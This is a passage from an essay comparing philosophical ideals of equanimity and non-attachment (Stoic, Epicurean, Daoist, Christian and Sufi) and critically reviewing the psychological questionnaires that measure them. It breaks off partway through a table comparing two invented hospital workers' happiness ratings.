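Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism in Athens around 300 BCE. He and his successors held that a happy life is one in agreement with nature, that virtue is all a person needs for it, and that virtue is a kind of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they classed health, wealth, reputation and even life as "indifferent", because having or losing them does not make a life better or worse. They accepted that a virtuous person is therefore as happy on the rack as she was the day before.

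The Stoics aimed to let go of the passions, which they considered a kind of mistake. In their view, a passion involves a judgement that something is good or bad, and another that a certain reaction to it is appropriate. They recognised four main types: distress at a present thing that seems bad, fear of a future one, delight in a present thing that seems good, and appetite for a future one. If Marta learns that she has heart disease and weeps, she has judged that illness is bad for her and that weeping is the right response. The Stoics would consider both judgements false, and think that her distress would end when she stopped making them.

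The Stoics thought a wise person would still have feelings. She has "good feelings" about things that really are good, such as virtuous actions and virtuous friends. She may also have "pre-emotions", reactions that come before she has judged anything, such as turning pale in a storm at sea. Pre-emotions are a lot like the first of the Buddha's two arrows, but Nyanaponika's meditator watches a feeling until it ends, while a Stoic corrects a belief about what is valuable.

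The Stoics held that virtue is the only good, but they called health a "preferred" indifferent, so a sensible person will eat well and exercise. Ancient critics thought this made no sense. If health is worth pursuing because it makes life go better, then it is good, and virtue isn't the only good. If it is worth pursuing for some other reason, then happiness isn't the aim of everything people do, which contradicts the Stoics' claim that it is. Scholars still debate the problem. One reply, which Jacob Klein has developed most fully, is that the value lies in choosing well and not in getting the thing chosen, just as the value of a dance lies in the dancing. People can't see the future, so choosing health is usually their best guess at what Zeus has planned. This may resolve the contradiction, but anyone who doesn't believe in a divine plan will need another reason to prefer health.

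Epicurus, who was teaching in Athens at about the same time, started from pleasure, which his *Letter to Menoeceus* calls "the alpha and omega of a happy life". By pleasure he means "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul", not drinking parties or expensive fish. Once the pain and trouble have gone, a person lacks nothing, so more treats won't improve her life.

Epicurus divides desires into groundless and natural ones. Some natural desires are necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or survival. People need food and shelter, for example, but the desire for the largest office on the corridor is probably groundless. He also thinks people must give up the fear of death and of gods who punish them. He argues that good and evil require awareness and death ends awareness, so death is nothing to us. He doesn't ask anyone to live on bread and water, though he says they give the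 highest pleasure to a hungry person. He recommends getting used to plain food because those who need luxury least enjoy it most.

Epicurus is a hedonist who recommends something very like equanimity. He comes close to the Buddhist commentary that counted freedom from pain as a pleasure. But he could not have agreed with Sāriputta that there is happiness where a person feels nothing, because his argument about death implies that a state without awareness is neither good nor bad. He is also too optimistic about misfortune. He says that natural wants are easy to satisfy, which is untrue in a famine, and that evils are either brief or mild, which is untrue of much chronic pain.

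### Zhuangzi and his wife's death

Zhuangzi was a Daoist philosopher in China in the fourth century BCE. Later writers probably added many of the stories in the book that bears his name, so the Zhuangzi in them is partly a character. In chapter 5, *The Seal of Virtue Complete*, translated by James Legge and published by the Chinese Text Project, his friend Huizi, a logician who often argues with him, asks how someone without "desires and passions" can still be a man. Zhuangzi replies that Huizi has misunderstood him, and that he only means the man's likes and dislikes do him no inward harm and the man doesn't try to add to his life.

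The best-known example is in chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi*, which the Chinese Text Project titles *Perfect Enjoyment*. When Zhuangzi's wife dies, Huizi comes to offer condolences and finds him squatting on the ground, drumming on a basin and singing. Huizi says that not crying would have been enough, and that singing is too much. Zhuangzi answers that of course her death affected him at first. Then he thought about the time before she had life, or a body, or breath. Each of these had come by a change, and her death was one more change, like the turn of the seasons. He stopped wailing because to go on would show that he didn't understand this.

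Zhuangzi grieved first and reasoned afterwards, so he was not training himself to feel nothing. But he doesn't explain why understanding a change should stop it hurting. Someone like Marta can understand why hospitals merge and still be hurt by a merger.

In chapter 24 of the *Zhuangzi* (*Xu Wu-gui* in the Chinese Text Project), a recluse tells a marquis that indulging his likes and dislikes will make his nature ill, while repressing them will make his eyes and ears suffer. Of the ideals in these traditions, this is the closest to non-attachment in the modern sense. In chapter 5, Shentu Jia, who has lost his feet, gets angry when people laugh at him but lets go of the anger when he visits his teacher. He says that in nineteen years there he has not noticed that his feet are missing. In the same chapter, Confucius explains that failure and success, or blame and praise, alternate like day and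 night and should not disturb a person's inner harmony. Someone who manages this keeps his pleasure, and it is always spring between him and the things around him.

It is harder to say why Zhuangzi thinks this is good, because he doubts that people know what enjoyment is. He says he can't tell whether they really enjoy the things they chase. Later he dreams that a skull refuses his offer to bring it back to life. In notes to a translation of chapter 18, Jordan, of the University of California, San Diego, writes that Buddhists stress that happiness can't last, while early Daoists stressed that nobody can be sure what it consists of.

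### Detachment, indifference and contentment before God

Meister Eckhart (c. 1260–1328) was a German Dominican friar who died before his trial for heresy ended (King 2017, *Unum necessarium*). He thought detachment was the "one thing" that Jesus calls necessary in Luke's gospel. He asked people to give up their affection for created things and, above all, their self-will. *Meister Eckhart and Prayer* (Mills 2000) quotes him telling young friars that hermitages and monasteries won't bring them peace, because their own self-will causes their trouble, and that they should take leave of themselves. He also says that a detached heart "desires nothing at all", so it cannot ask God for anything (extracts in The Culturium's *The formless free state*).

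Eckhart compares a detached mind to a mountain of lead in a breath of wind. Mills also quotes him telling listeners to love strangers as their own and to rejoice in other people's joys, which seems to conflict with the indifference that image suggests. Eckhart reconciles the two by dividing a person into outer and inner. The outer person can be busy while the inner one is still, as the boards of a door swing while the hinge stays in its place. It isn't obvious that someone whose inner self cannot be moved by joy is really rejoicing with anybody. Mills, who was sometimes kept awake for hours by a door banging in the wind, also wished that Eckhart had given more advice on how to acquire stillness.

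Eckhart says that no one is happier than the most detached person, but he praises detachment mainly because God has it. He holds that God is God because of his immovable detachment, so a detached person resembles God as closely as a creature can, and God is bound to give himself to a detached heart.

Ignatius of Loyola, the Spanish founder of the Jesuits, put "indifference" near the start of his *Spiritual Exercises*, a sixteenth-century manual for retreats. He held that people exist to praise and serve God, and that everything else on earth exists to help them do it. They should use things as far as they help and give them up as far as they get in the way. This requires indifference wherever people are free to choose, so that they do not want health more than illness, wealth more than poverty, honour more than disgrace or a long life more than a short one. Later he compares such a person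 to a balance at rest, ready to tip towards whatever serves God better. A Stoic would choose health unless she had a reason not to, but Ignatius wants people to wait until they know which choice serves God.

Sufis, the mystics of Islam, use the word *riḍā* for contentment with what God decrees. They credit Rābiʿa, a woman who lived in Basra in the eighth century, with saying that a servant of God is content when misfortune pleases him as much as blessing. Al-Qushayrī, an eleventh-century Sufi, recorded a dispute over whether people can reach contentment by effort or only receive it as a gift. He held that nobody should be content with sins, although God decrees those too. The theologian al-Ghazālī, a generation later, argued that a contented person may still ask God for things. Unlike Eckhart's detached heart, a contented Sufi can therefore pray for her sick child to recover. Al-Ghazālī thought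 contentment came from love for God, because a lover may not notice a wound, or may accept it because the beloved inflicted it.

### Is there a common core?

Many readers have thought these writers were describing the same thing. The Culturium, for example, introduces Eckhart by pointing to parallels with Buddhist and Vedic literature. The writers do all think that people suffer partly because of how they relate to what they have and want, and that they can learn to relate to it differently. Several also give nearly the same list of things that shouldn't shake a person, including success and failure, honour and disgrace, and wealth and poverty.

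Some of the similarity between these traditions is inherited. The *Gita* and the Buddhist discourses come from the same Indian religious culture, and Christian writers borrowed from the Stoics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that the monk Evagrius turned the Stoic idea of freedom from passion into what became the seven deadly sins. Zhuangzi is better evidence for a common core, because he lived long before Buddhism reached China and had no known contact with the Greeks. If he and the Stoics independently concluded that a loss hurts less when we change how we think about it, they were probably right.

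Philosophers of religion have a related dispute about mystical experience. Walter Stace held that mystics everywhere have much the same experience and describe it in the language of their own religions. Steven Katz replied that a mystic's beliefs shape the experience itself. The dispute doesn't apply to several of these writers, such as Epicurus, who reached an untroubled mind by thinking about food and death, not through mystical experience.

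These ideals share a modest claim about psychology, but they are not one doctrine. The differences appear when someone could have calm without the other things these writers valued. If Arjuna had walked off the battlefield in perfect calm, Krishna would still have sent him back. The Stoics would not have called a serene person happy if she lacked virtue. Ignatius wanted indifference for the choice that follows it, and Eckhart and the Sufis valued a quiet mind for its relation to God. Zhuangzi comes closest to valuing calm for its own sake, although he also praises it for keeping people from harm.

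Epicurus says that nobody can live pleasantly without living prudently, honourably and justly. He would therefore have to say that a contented crook was either secretly troubled or living well. He would also have the least trouble with a questionnaire about calm, because if Marta truthfully reported a quiet mind and no pain, he would conclude that her life was going well. A Stoic would still want to know whether she was wise, and Ignatius would ask what she had decided to do.

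## Questionnaires that measure non-attachment and equanimity

Most people who fill in questionnaires have no view on Epicurus or the jhānas. Psychologists who measure equanimity and non-attachment have therefore had to define both without the religious and philosophical reasons for wanting them, and write statements that a nurse or a student can rate in a few seconds.

### Two definitions of equanimity

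Psychologists often start from the definition of equanimity in *Moving beyond Mindfulness*, which is even-mindedness towards all experiences. Before that paper, meditation researchers had mostly measured *mindfulness*, which they usually describe as paying attention to the present moment on purpose and without judging it. The paper argues that mindfulness has several components and that some of these are actually equanimity. Noticing an experience is different from taking it calmly, since someone with a toothache might notice every detail of the pain and hate all of it.

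The definition covers pleasant experiences as well as unpleasant ones, so someone who stays calm in a crisis but is too excited to sleep the night before a holiday meets only half of it.

Hadash and colleagues proposed a second definition of equanimity in 2016, the decoupling model. People usually want what feels pleasant and want to be rid of what doesn't, and the model defines equanimity as the separation of wanting from feeling tone. *Development and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16* (Rogers, Shires and Cayoun, 2020) explains that people with little equanimity want things according to how pleasant they are, while people with a lot want them because of their values, concern for others and long-term goals. The model is close to the account of craving in the early discourses, and it leaves room for wholesome desire.

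The table shows invented ratings for one day at the hospital. Marta and her colleague Ines give each event the same pleasantness rating, from −3 to +3. The urge ratings run from −3 (a strong urge to get away from something) to +3 (a strong urge to get it or keep it going).

| Event | Pleasantness (both) | Marta's urge | Ines's urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from the director | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Birthday cake | +2 | +3 | +1 |
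| Memo about parking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call to an angry supplier | −2 | −3 | +2 |
| Toothache | −3 | −3 | −1 |

Marta's urges follow the pleasantness of things almost exactly (*r* = 0.98), and Ines's hardly follow it at all (*r* = 0.09). Ines enjoys the praise and dislikes the phone call as much as Marta does, but she wants to make the call because the wards are about to run out of gloves. A third colleague who felt very little would also rate her urges at zero, but she would rate pleasantness at zero too, so a researcher with both sets of ratings could tell her apart from Ines.

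Correlations like these are only rough evidence. A violinist who loves practising and also thinks it worthwhile would show as high a correlation as Marta, though she may not crave anything. Careless ratings would produce a low correlation that had nothing to do with equanimity.

Measuring this properly also takes many ratings. In *Examining the Decoupling Model of Equanimity in Mindfulness Training*, 82 adults who had never meditated reported on their experience two or three times a day, 52 times in all, before and during a three-week course. Most researchers have used quicker methods. When Hadash's team first tested their model, they gave 191 people existing questionnaires about tolerating distress, suppressing thoughts, fearing one's own anxiety and reacting to sad moods. As Juneau and colleagues point out, this measures equanimity only towards unpleasant things, so someone who gets too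 excited about pleasant things could still get the highest score.

### Thirty statements about letting go

Sahdra, Shaver and Brown published the Nonattachment Scale (NAS) in 2010. *Nonattachment Scale (NAS)* (Devine, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sahdra's team built it. Nine experts from three major Buddhist traditions rated how well each of 135 candidate statements fitted their understanding of non-attachment. Seventy-five statements got consistently high ratings across the traditions. The team then used answers from American students and other adults to cut these to the 30 that went together best.

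People rate how much they agree with each statement from 1 to 6. The statements include "I can let go of regrets and feelings of dissatisfaction about the past" and "When pleasant experiences end, I am fine moving on to what comes next". Two months after the merger, Marta might give herself a 2 for the first and a 5 for the second, since she has never minded when a party ends. Researchers reverse the scores for a few statements, such as "If things aren't turning out the way I want, I get upset".

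Nine experts from three traditions had to agree on the statements, so they are unlikely to favor one school, but they probably also leave out anything that only one tradition insists on. Devine's group say that the scale measures non-attachment as it might appear in everyday life, and the remaining statements fit that description.

Krägeloh, Medvedev and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Mechanisms of Mindfulness*, checked the statements more strictly, with a *Rasch model* and the answers of 434 people. A Rasch model gives each person a level, θ, and each statement a difficulty, *b*. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers, the chance that the person agrees depends only on the gap between the two:

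$$P(\text{agree})=\frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

If θ and *b* are equal, the chance is 50%, and if θ is higher by 2, it is about 88%. A statement fits the model badly if very non-attached people are not much more likely than others to agree with it, or if answers to it depend on something other than non-attachment. Krägeloh's group got a satisfactory fit after removing four statements and grouping some that overlapped. The remaining 26 seem to measure roughly one thing, but the model can't show that it is non-attachment as a Buddhist teacher would understand it.

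Thirty statements take a while to answer, so researchers have made two short forms. Elphinstone, Sahdra and Ciarrochi tested a seven-statement version, the NAS-7, on 504 Americans and Australians in *Living well by letting go* (2020). Its correlations with other measures were almost the same as those of the long form. People with higher scores reported more well-being, fewer depressive symptoms and less materialism, and were more likely to say that they acted for their own reasons. The statements were related to one another in the same way across the samples, so a given score should mean much the same for Australians as for Americans.

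The other short form, the NAS-SF, has eight statements. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, a paper on jhāna-like meditation, lists it among its measures. A short questionnaire with six possible answers per statement is a coarse measure for experienced meditators. Someone who already marks 6 for every statement can't score any higher, even if ten more years of practice change her a great deal.

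### Letting go of who you think you are

For many Buddhists, the attachment that matters most is to oneself. In *Letting Go of Self*, Whitehead, Bates and colleagues (2018) point out that this includes attachment to good opinions of oneself. A student who clings to the idea that she is a good student may get defensive or run other people down when she gets a bad mark. Marta did something like this when she decided she was good at saving money and then left a colleague's name out of her report.

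Whitehead's team wanted a questionnaire to measure this kind of attachment. They started with 30 statements based on Buddhist and Hindu texts and modern teachers. They then consulted seven experienced teachers and practitioners of Theravāda, Mahāyāna and Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy, which led to another 86 statements. The teachers rated all 116 for clarity and fit.

The Nonattachment to Self Scale measures a relaxed attitude to one's thoughts about oneself. In Buddhism, letting go of the self mostly means coming to see that there is no separate, lasting self to hold on to. Few members of the public have an opinion on that, so the team developing the scale removed most of the statements about it. They then analysed the answers of 445 people, most of them psychology students, and cut the remaining 64 statements to seven. These include "I can let go of unhelpful thoughts about myself"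 and "I can experience my personal ups and downs without getting caught up in them". A Christian who is certain that she has an immortal soul could agree with all seven, so the scale does not measure the insight that a monk hopes to gain by meditating.

In two further samples, of 388 and 338 students, the scale had high internal consistency (alpha was 0.88 and 0.91). In the first sample, scores correlated at 0.71 with the NAS-7, 0.72 with self-compassion, 0.56 with mindfulness and −0.51 with symptoms of depression. People with some contemplative practice scored about three points higher than those with none, on a scale from 7 to 49. That is a little over a third of a standard deviation in both samples, although the paper reports 0.48 for the second. The team also asked 29 people to answer again, most commonly after 36 days, and found a test–retest correlation of 0.80. With so few people,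 the true figure could be from about 0.6 to 0.9.

A correlation of 0.71 means that the new scale and the NAS-7 share about half their variation, so it is reasonable to ask whether researchers need both. Whitehead's team found that a model in which the two qualities could differ fitted clearly better than one in which they were identical. This is a low standard, since two qualities can differ and still be much alike. Their regressions are more persuasive. When they used both scores to predict depression, non-attachment to self had a weight of 0.37 and general non-attachment had a weight of 0.20, and the result for stress was similar. General non-attachment was the better predictor of psychological well-being. It makes sense that attachment to an idea of oneself would matter more for depression, because depressed people often think badly of themselves.

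### Excitement as the opposite of equanimity

Juneau's team built the EQUA-S to cover both definitions of equanimity. Eight of its fourteen statements are about even-mindedness and describe staying calm when things go wrong. The other six are about what the team call *hedonic independence*, which comes from the decoupling model. All six describe its opposite, such as "I often wish to prolong the moments when I feel a strong pleasure" and "When I anticipate a situation or something that I like, I get very excited". People therefore score high on hedonic independence by saying that these statements are rarely true of them.

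The two halves of equanimity correlated at only 0.17 among the 265 French adults, so they share about 3% of their variation. This suggests that equanimity is not a single quality. The halves are also related to quite different things, as these correlations from the same study show.

| | Even-mindedness | Hedonic independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.74 | −0.18 |
| Letting thoughts and feelings pass without reacting | 0.54 | 0.16 |
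| Expecting the worst after a bad event | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Sensitivity to reward | −0.01 | −0.44 |
| Problem eating | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Frequency of addictive behaviours | −0.13 | −0.25 |

Even-mindedness is associated with coping well with trouble, and hedonic independence with not overdoing pleasures. The second association fits the Buddhist account of craving, since people who said they were less drawn to pleasant things also reported fewer problems with food, tobacco, video games and similar pleasures. But both scores come from the same people's descriptions of their own self-control, so the association is weaker evidence than a link to, say, records of their cigarette spending would be.

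Juneau and colleagues suggest that the two halves may be more closely related in meditators because practice develops both. A large sample of experienced meditators would settle whether this is so. Another explanation is that some of the six statements are not about craving. Wishing to prolong a pleasure is very close to the Buddhist definition of craving, but being excited about a present is not. A person delighted by an unexpected bunch of roses loses points on the EQUA-S, even though Ricard, who co-authored it, sees no reason to give up the scent of a rose.

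The published averages for hedonic independence also look odd. The team reports about 3.9 out of 5, against about 3.0 for even-mindedness, and suggests that hedonic independence may be more common in the general population. That would mean most French adults rarely get excited about presents and seldom wish that a pleasure would last. The 3.9 is more likely an average of the answers before reverse-scoring, in which case it indicates low hedonic independence.

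### Acceptance and non-reactivity

The Equanimity Scale-16 (ES-16) follows Hadash's team in dividing equanimity into acceptance of experience and non-reactivity to it. Rogers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. A grieving person may be overwhelmed by emotion and fully accept that she is. Another person may react little to a parent's death but be unable to accept that the two of them were never close. Neither has equanimity, which requires both acceptance and non-reactivity. This is a good argument against earlier questionnaires that treated equanimity as acceptance alone. However, the definition has the awkward implication that Zhuangzi lacked equanimity until he stopped wailing for his wife and started drumming.

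The team collected 517 statements from twenty existing questionnaires on mindfulness and related qualities. They kept a statement only if it was about acceptance, non-reactivity or the opposite of one of them, and if at least three of four reviewers thought it represented equanimity. They added two statements of their own and gave the resulting 42 to 223 adults. The final questionnaire uses 16 of the 42 statements. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88, and the test–retest correlation was 0.87 among the 73 people who answered again two to six weeks later. Scores also correlated in the expected directions with the Nonattachment Scale, life satisfaction, tolerance of distress and symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress.

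*Confirmation and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16 (ES-16)* reports a second test of the scale on 395 adults. Internal consistency was 0.90, measured by omega, which is like alpha but allows some statements to be better indicators than others. The test–retest correlation over four weeks was 0.81 among 161 people. Equanimity could still be trainable, because if everyone in a meditation course gained three points, they would keep their order and the correlation would still be high.

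The second study also tested whether acceptance and non-reactivity are separate qualities. A model with one quality fitted about as well as a model with two, as long as statements with similar wording could be related to each other. So did a third model, in which every statement reflected both general equanimity and one of the two parts. The two factors in the first study are weak evidence that the qualities are separate, because the reviewers included only statements about acceptance or non-reactivity. Statements about something else might have produced a third factor.

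Other questionnaires about equanimity have quite different contents. Rogers's team criticize several of them. One included the statement "trying to practice equanimity", which a person can agree with after years of failure, and which assumes that she knows the word. The Equanimity Barriers Scale covers obstacles to equanimity rather than how much of it a person has. According to Juneau and colleagues, a scale developed in China counts "I am full of energy" towards equanimity. *Equanimity and the Attenuation of Psychological Distress*, a Monash University thesis, draws on people's own accounts of equanimity and arrives at a questionnaire with two parts, "Centring" and "Resonating". The second is about extending one's sense of self beyond the body, which few people would call even-mindedness. It is therefore worth checking which statements people rated before comparing two studies of "equanimity".

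Few of the people in these first studies were Buddhists. In Whitehead's first sample, 8% identified with a contemplative tradition. Among the French adults, 18% of one half and 11% of the other had some meditation practice. More than half of the people in the first study of the ES-16 had a postgraduate education. These samples may be adequate for measuring calm in the general population, but they don't show whether a lifelong Buddhist in Thailand or Sri Lanka would read the statements the same way, or would be more reluctant than an Australian student to say that she has let go of things.

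### Equanimity or a placid temperament

The largest number in the EQUA-S study is the correlation of −0.74 between even-mindedness and neuroticism, among the 134 people who answered both sets of questions. It means that the two share 55% of their variation. Even that is probably too low, because random error in the answers pulls every correlation towards zero. The usual correction is to divide by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

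$$\frac{0.74}{\sqrt{0.85\times 0.84}}\approx 0.88$$

On this estimate, the two questionnaires share about three-quarters of their variation, because their items are so similar. For example, "Stress situations emotionally disturb me" would fit either one.

After Juneau's team controlled for neuroticism, age and sex, even-minded people were still more likely to let thoughts and feelings pass without reacting (0.38). Their advantage in acting with awareness and not judging their inner experience was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a good part of even-mindedness, but not all of it, is low neuroticism.

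A defender of the questionnaire could say that this is to be expected, since people whose equanimity makes them worry less will describe themselves as people who don't worry. But some people have been placid by temperament since they were toddlers, and a questionnaire gives the same score to one of them and to a nun who was once a terrible worrier and has meditated for twenty years. Buddhist writers care about this difference, and Murphy's contrast between the monk's equanimity and the householder's is about where calm comes from.

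The overlap also weakens the common finding that people with more equanimity are less depressed. Psychologists already knew that people low in neuroticism are less depressed, so these studies may only be repeating that result. *Role of Equanimity on the Mediation Model of Neuroticism, Perceived Stress* addresses this by examining neuroticism, stress, equanimity and depressive symptoms together. It concludes that equanimity both lies on the path from neuroticism to depression and weakens that link, so that anxious people with a lot of equanimity are less likely to become depressed. The variation explained rises from 41.4% to 42.9% in some of its models and is 64.6% in the model where equanimity weakens the link. The first gain is tiny. The second is large, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers had shown that equanimity scores measure something well apart from neuroticism. The paper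 also contrasts equanimity, which it says people can learn, with neuroticism, which it says is hard to change. If the two scores overlap as much as the French data suggest, they can't differ that much in how easy they are to change.

Overlap with mindfulness is harder to judge because psychologists disagree about what mindfulness is. Rogers and colleagues count at least eight questionnaires in wide use, and researchers have divided the quality into anywhere from one to five parts. In the French study, even-mindedness correlated at 0.54 with one of the five parts, not reacting to inner experience, and at 0.02 with another, observing. People who noticed their sensations more, such as the feel of walking, were no calmer than others. This gives some support to the claim in *Moving beyond Mindfulness* that earlier researchers had put two different things under one name. But the ES-16 can't support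 that claim independently, because many of its statements come from mindfulness questionnaires.

### Calm and numbness

Buddhaghosa worried that people would mistake not noticing things for equanimity, and questionnaire designers have too. They checked for this confusion mainly by also giving people questionnaires about numbness.

The results are mildly reassuring. In the French study, *alexithymia*, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, was almost unrelated to both halves of the EQUA-S (about −0.1), and even-mindedness was unrelated to the habit of hiding one's emotions (0.05). Whitehead's team found a correlation of −0.11 between non-attachment to self and dissociation, which includes feeling that one's body isn't one's own. People who scored high on non-attachment to self were also slightly more aware of their surroundings (0.25) and of their inner states (0.18),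 which is hard to explain if they are emotionally numb rather than calm and alert.

A correlation near zero, though, means only that numb people are about as common among high scorers as among low scorers, not that they are rare. If one person in ten in the population has trouble recognising feelings, so will roughly one in ten people with very high equanimity scores, and their scores can't be used to identify them. This hardly affects a study of averages, but it is important to a therapist or meditation teacher who wants to know about one person.

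Hedonic independence is the weakest point here. All six statements describe being excited or absorbed by something pleasant, so a person can score high by no longer getting excited about anything. Loss of interest and pleasure is a main symptom of depression. Ines, who enjoys praise without needing it, and a man too depressed to look forward to his daughter's wedding would both deny all six. The French study didn't measure depression, so it couldn't show how often this happens. It does give a small warning, since people with high hedonic independence were slightly less likely to say that they respond to a bad event by planning what to do next (−0.22), whereas even-minded people were slightly more likely to say so (0.28).

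Adding statements about how pleasant things feel would help, as the invented ratings for Marta and Ines suggest, and so would adding statements about other people. Following Buddhaghosa, a researcher could count a high equanimity score as good only when a measure of kindness is also high.

### Whether people can see their own clinging

All these questionnaires depend on people knowing how attached they are. If craving distorts judgement in the way Ekman and colleagues describe, the people who cling most will have trouble reporting it accurately. During the summer when she was arguing about whose savings they were, Marta would probably have believed she deserved a high score on "I can take joy in others' achievements without feeling envious".

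Practice could distort the answers the other way. A beginner who spends a week watching her mind may notice that she wants something every few seconds, and she might then rate herself lower than before the course even though she clings no more than she used to. Researchers who compare scores before and after meditation training have to account for both this and the opposite risk that people who have paid for a course want to believe it worked.

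The Nonattachment Scale's instructions, which Devine's group print, encourage honest answers by asking people to respond according to what really reflects their experience, not what they think it should be. Rogers's team also gave people a short questionnaire designed to identify those who describe themselves too favourably. Both precautions are aimed at people who knowingly give inaccurate answers, and neither helps with someone who is sincerely mistaken. High test–retest correlations don't help either, since people can misjudge themselves in the same way each time.

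The wording of the statements has some effect on scores. All seven statements in the Nonattachment to Self Scale describe an admirable person, because Whitehead's team dropped many negatively worded statements that didn't form a clean group. A person who thinks well of herself, or who tends to agree with statements in general, will score high. On the hedonic independence statements, a tendency to agree lowers the score. Agreeing raises the score on half of the eight even-mindedness statements and lowers it on the other half, which is the best arrangement of the three. Even there, men scored about 0.6 of a standard deviation higher than women, perhaps because they are calmer or perhaps because fewer of them will report that stress upsets them.

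The obvious remedy is to ask other people. Sahdra, Ciarrochi and colleagues did something like this with adolescents in 2015, and reported that non-attachment predicted, independently of empathy, which of them their peers nominated as helpful and considerate. This is better evidence than another correlation between questionnaires, because the classmates had no stake in how the adolescents saw themselves. But it is evidence about kindness, and a helpful person can be very attached to being thought helpful. A direct test would ask people who know someone well to rate her on the same thirty statements she uses to rate herself. Marta's raters would be her husband, the office staff, and the junior colleague whose name she left out of her report.

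## A theory of lasting happiness and the questionnaires built to test it

The EQUA-S and the Nonattachment Scale measure how people respond to what happens to them, but they don't explain why people who respond calmly should be happier or why their happiness should last. In *Self-Centeredness and Selflessness*, Dambrun and Ricard (2011) offered an explanation that begins with how people experience themselves. Michaël Dambrun is a social psychologist at Clermont-Ferrand in France, and Ricard is the monk whose account of sukha was taken up by psychologists in 2005. The 2011 paper contained no new data on happiness, so Dambrun and colleagues have since written questionnaires to test the theory.

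### Two ways of experiencing oneself

Dambrun and Ricard think that a person who feels she is a solid, permanent thing, separate from everything around her, will treat herself as the center of everything and her own condition as more important than anyone else's. She will pursue what gratifies her and avoid what doesn't. When she succeeds, she feels pleasure, joy and satisfaction, but she soon gets used to them. When she fails, she feels frustration, anger, hostility or jealousy, which they call afflictive emotions. Because her happiness rises and falls with events, they call it *fluctuating happiness*.

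Now suppose that a person's sense of self is flexible and that she feels closely connected with other people and her surroundings. She tries to live in harmony with them and with her own deeper aspirations, which makes her prone to benevolent emotions such as empathy, compassion and respect. Because these emotions depend little on events (people can love someone who doesn't love them back), she becomes emotionally stable. She also feels in harmony with herself, with others and with the world. Stability and harmony produce *authentic–durable happiness*, a lasting contentment and inner peace that depend little on circumstances. If Marta had felt this connected to the rest of the finance office, her colleague's cheaper supplier would have pleased her as much as one of her own.

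The theory draws heavily on Buddhism, but its causal chains start from the sense of self rather than from feeling tone and craving. Like the Nonattachment to Self Scale, it also sets a lower standard than a Buddhist teacher would, since people only have to feel less cut off from everything else.

The step from benevolence to stability is the least convincing. Someone who feels connected to many people has more to grieve over, as the Dalai Lama's tears and Buddhaghosa's warning about compassion suggest. The selfless chain includes emotional stability as a result but has no separate step where a person learns to feel for others without being overwhelmed.

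In the later paper *Self-centeredness and selflessness*, Dambrun (2017) stresses that self-centred and selfless functioning tend to conflict but are not simple opposites. A withdrawn man who wants little and cares about nobody would be low on both. Dambrun also expects happiness and self-centredness to influence each other, so becoming happier may make people less self-centred.

### Lasting happiness as a raised baseline

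Swapan Samanta, a researcher in Kolkata, has a different explanation of why some happiness lasts. Samanta (2026), in *From spike to baseline*, starts from a fact that Dambrun and Ricard also rely on, that people get used to good fortune. In a famous comparison from 1978, lottery winners and people newly paralysed were much closer in settled happiness than anyone had expected. If highs fade, lasting well-being must depend on the ordinary level between them. Samanta describes a meditator's level of consciousness over time as a wave:

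$$\psi(t)=B(t)+A(t)\cdot g(\nu t)$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, the meditator's level between sessions, $A$ is how far a session lifts her above it, $\nu$ is how often she practises, $g$ is the shape of a single session, and $d$ is its length. A beginner has tall, rare spikes on a low baseline. Over the years the spikes shrink, practice becomes briefer and more frequent, and the baseline rises until only a high, flat line remains. Samanta attributes all four changes to the closing of a felt distance between the meditator and whatever she is practising towards. He imagines a newcomer three weeks into a retreat who is radiant and moved to tears by ordinary things, but will lose that radiance when the retreat ends. He compares her with a man who has practised for forty years, who just eats his rice and washes his bowl, and whose evenness will last.

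Samanta distinguishes equanimity from numbness, in which the swings disappear but the baseline stays low. A researcher therefore has to measure both the baseline and the swings, which many questionnaires don't do.

But Samanta's assumptions allow only a small rise in the baseline. He assumes that sessions get shorter about as fast as they get more frequent, so $d\nu$, the share of the day they fill, hardly changes. He also holds that the total amount of consciousness stays roughly the same and only spreads out. The baseline can therefore rise by no more than $A\,d\nu$. If a meditator's ordinary level is 4 and she reaches 10 for one of her sixteen waking hours, spreading out the peak raises her baseline to $4+6\times\frac{1}{16}$, or about 4.4. A large rise would require practice to add something new, and so would Samanta's prediction that mature meditators' moods will vary less around a *higher*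 mean. He calls the equations heuristics, not measured laws, but even as heuristics they don't support that prediction.

Samanta and Dambrun also disagree about how calm relates to warmth toward others. Samanta treats them as separate achievements, so he expects to find calm meditators who still care only about their own circle, and warm people who are easily upset. In Dambrun and Ricard's theory, calm comes largely from warmth, so both sorts of people should be unusual. A study could test this difference, but Samanta has no data, and he says nobody has yet built a validated measure of either the felt distance or the evenness of a person's regard for others.

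### What the two scales ask

In *Measuring happiness* (2012), Dambrun, Ricard and colleagues built one scale for each kind of happiness. They surveyed 735 people in six French samples between 2004 and 2010, and most of the samples were local adults rather than students.

The Subjective Fluctuating Happiness Scale has ten statements, such as "My level of happiness is rather unstable, sometimes high, sometimes low". People rate how much they agree with each from 1 to 7. The first version had five statements. Its alpha was only 0.70 in a pilot study of 320 students, so the team added five more statements. The longer scale had an alpha of 0.89.

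The Subjective Authentic–Durable Happiness Scale asks people to rate their "regular level of happiness" in life on 13 words or short phrases, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Eight belong to *contentment*: overall well-being, happiness, pleasure, bliss, satisfaction, beatitude, fulfilment and joy. Five belong to *inner peace*: peace of mind, serenity, inner peace, inner calm and plenitude. Three additional items are negative, such as unhappiness. They don't count towards the score but are used to identify people who give every item the same rating. Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.93.

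The score is the average of all 13 ratings, so people can reach the same score in very different ways. Suppose Marta fills in the scale a month after her promotion, while she is delighted and sleeping badly, and her calmer colleague Ines fills it in on the same day.

| | Marta | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Eight contentment ratings | 6 each (48 in total) | seven 4s and one 5 (33 in total) |
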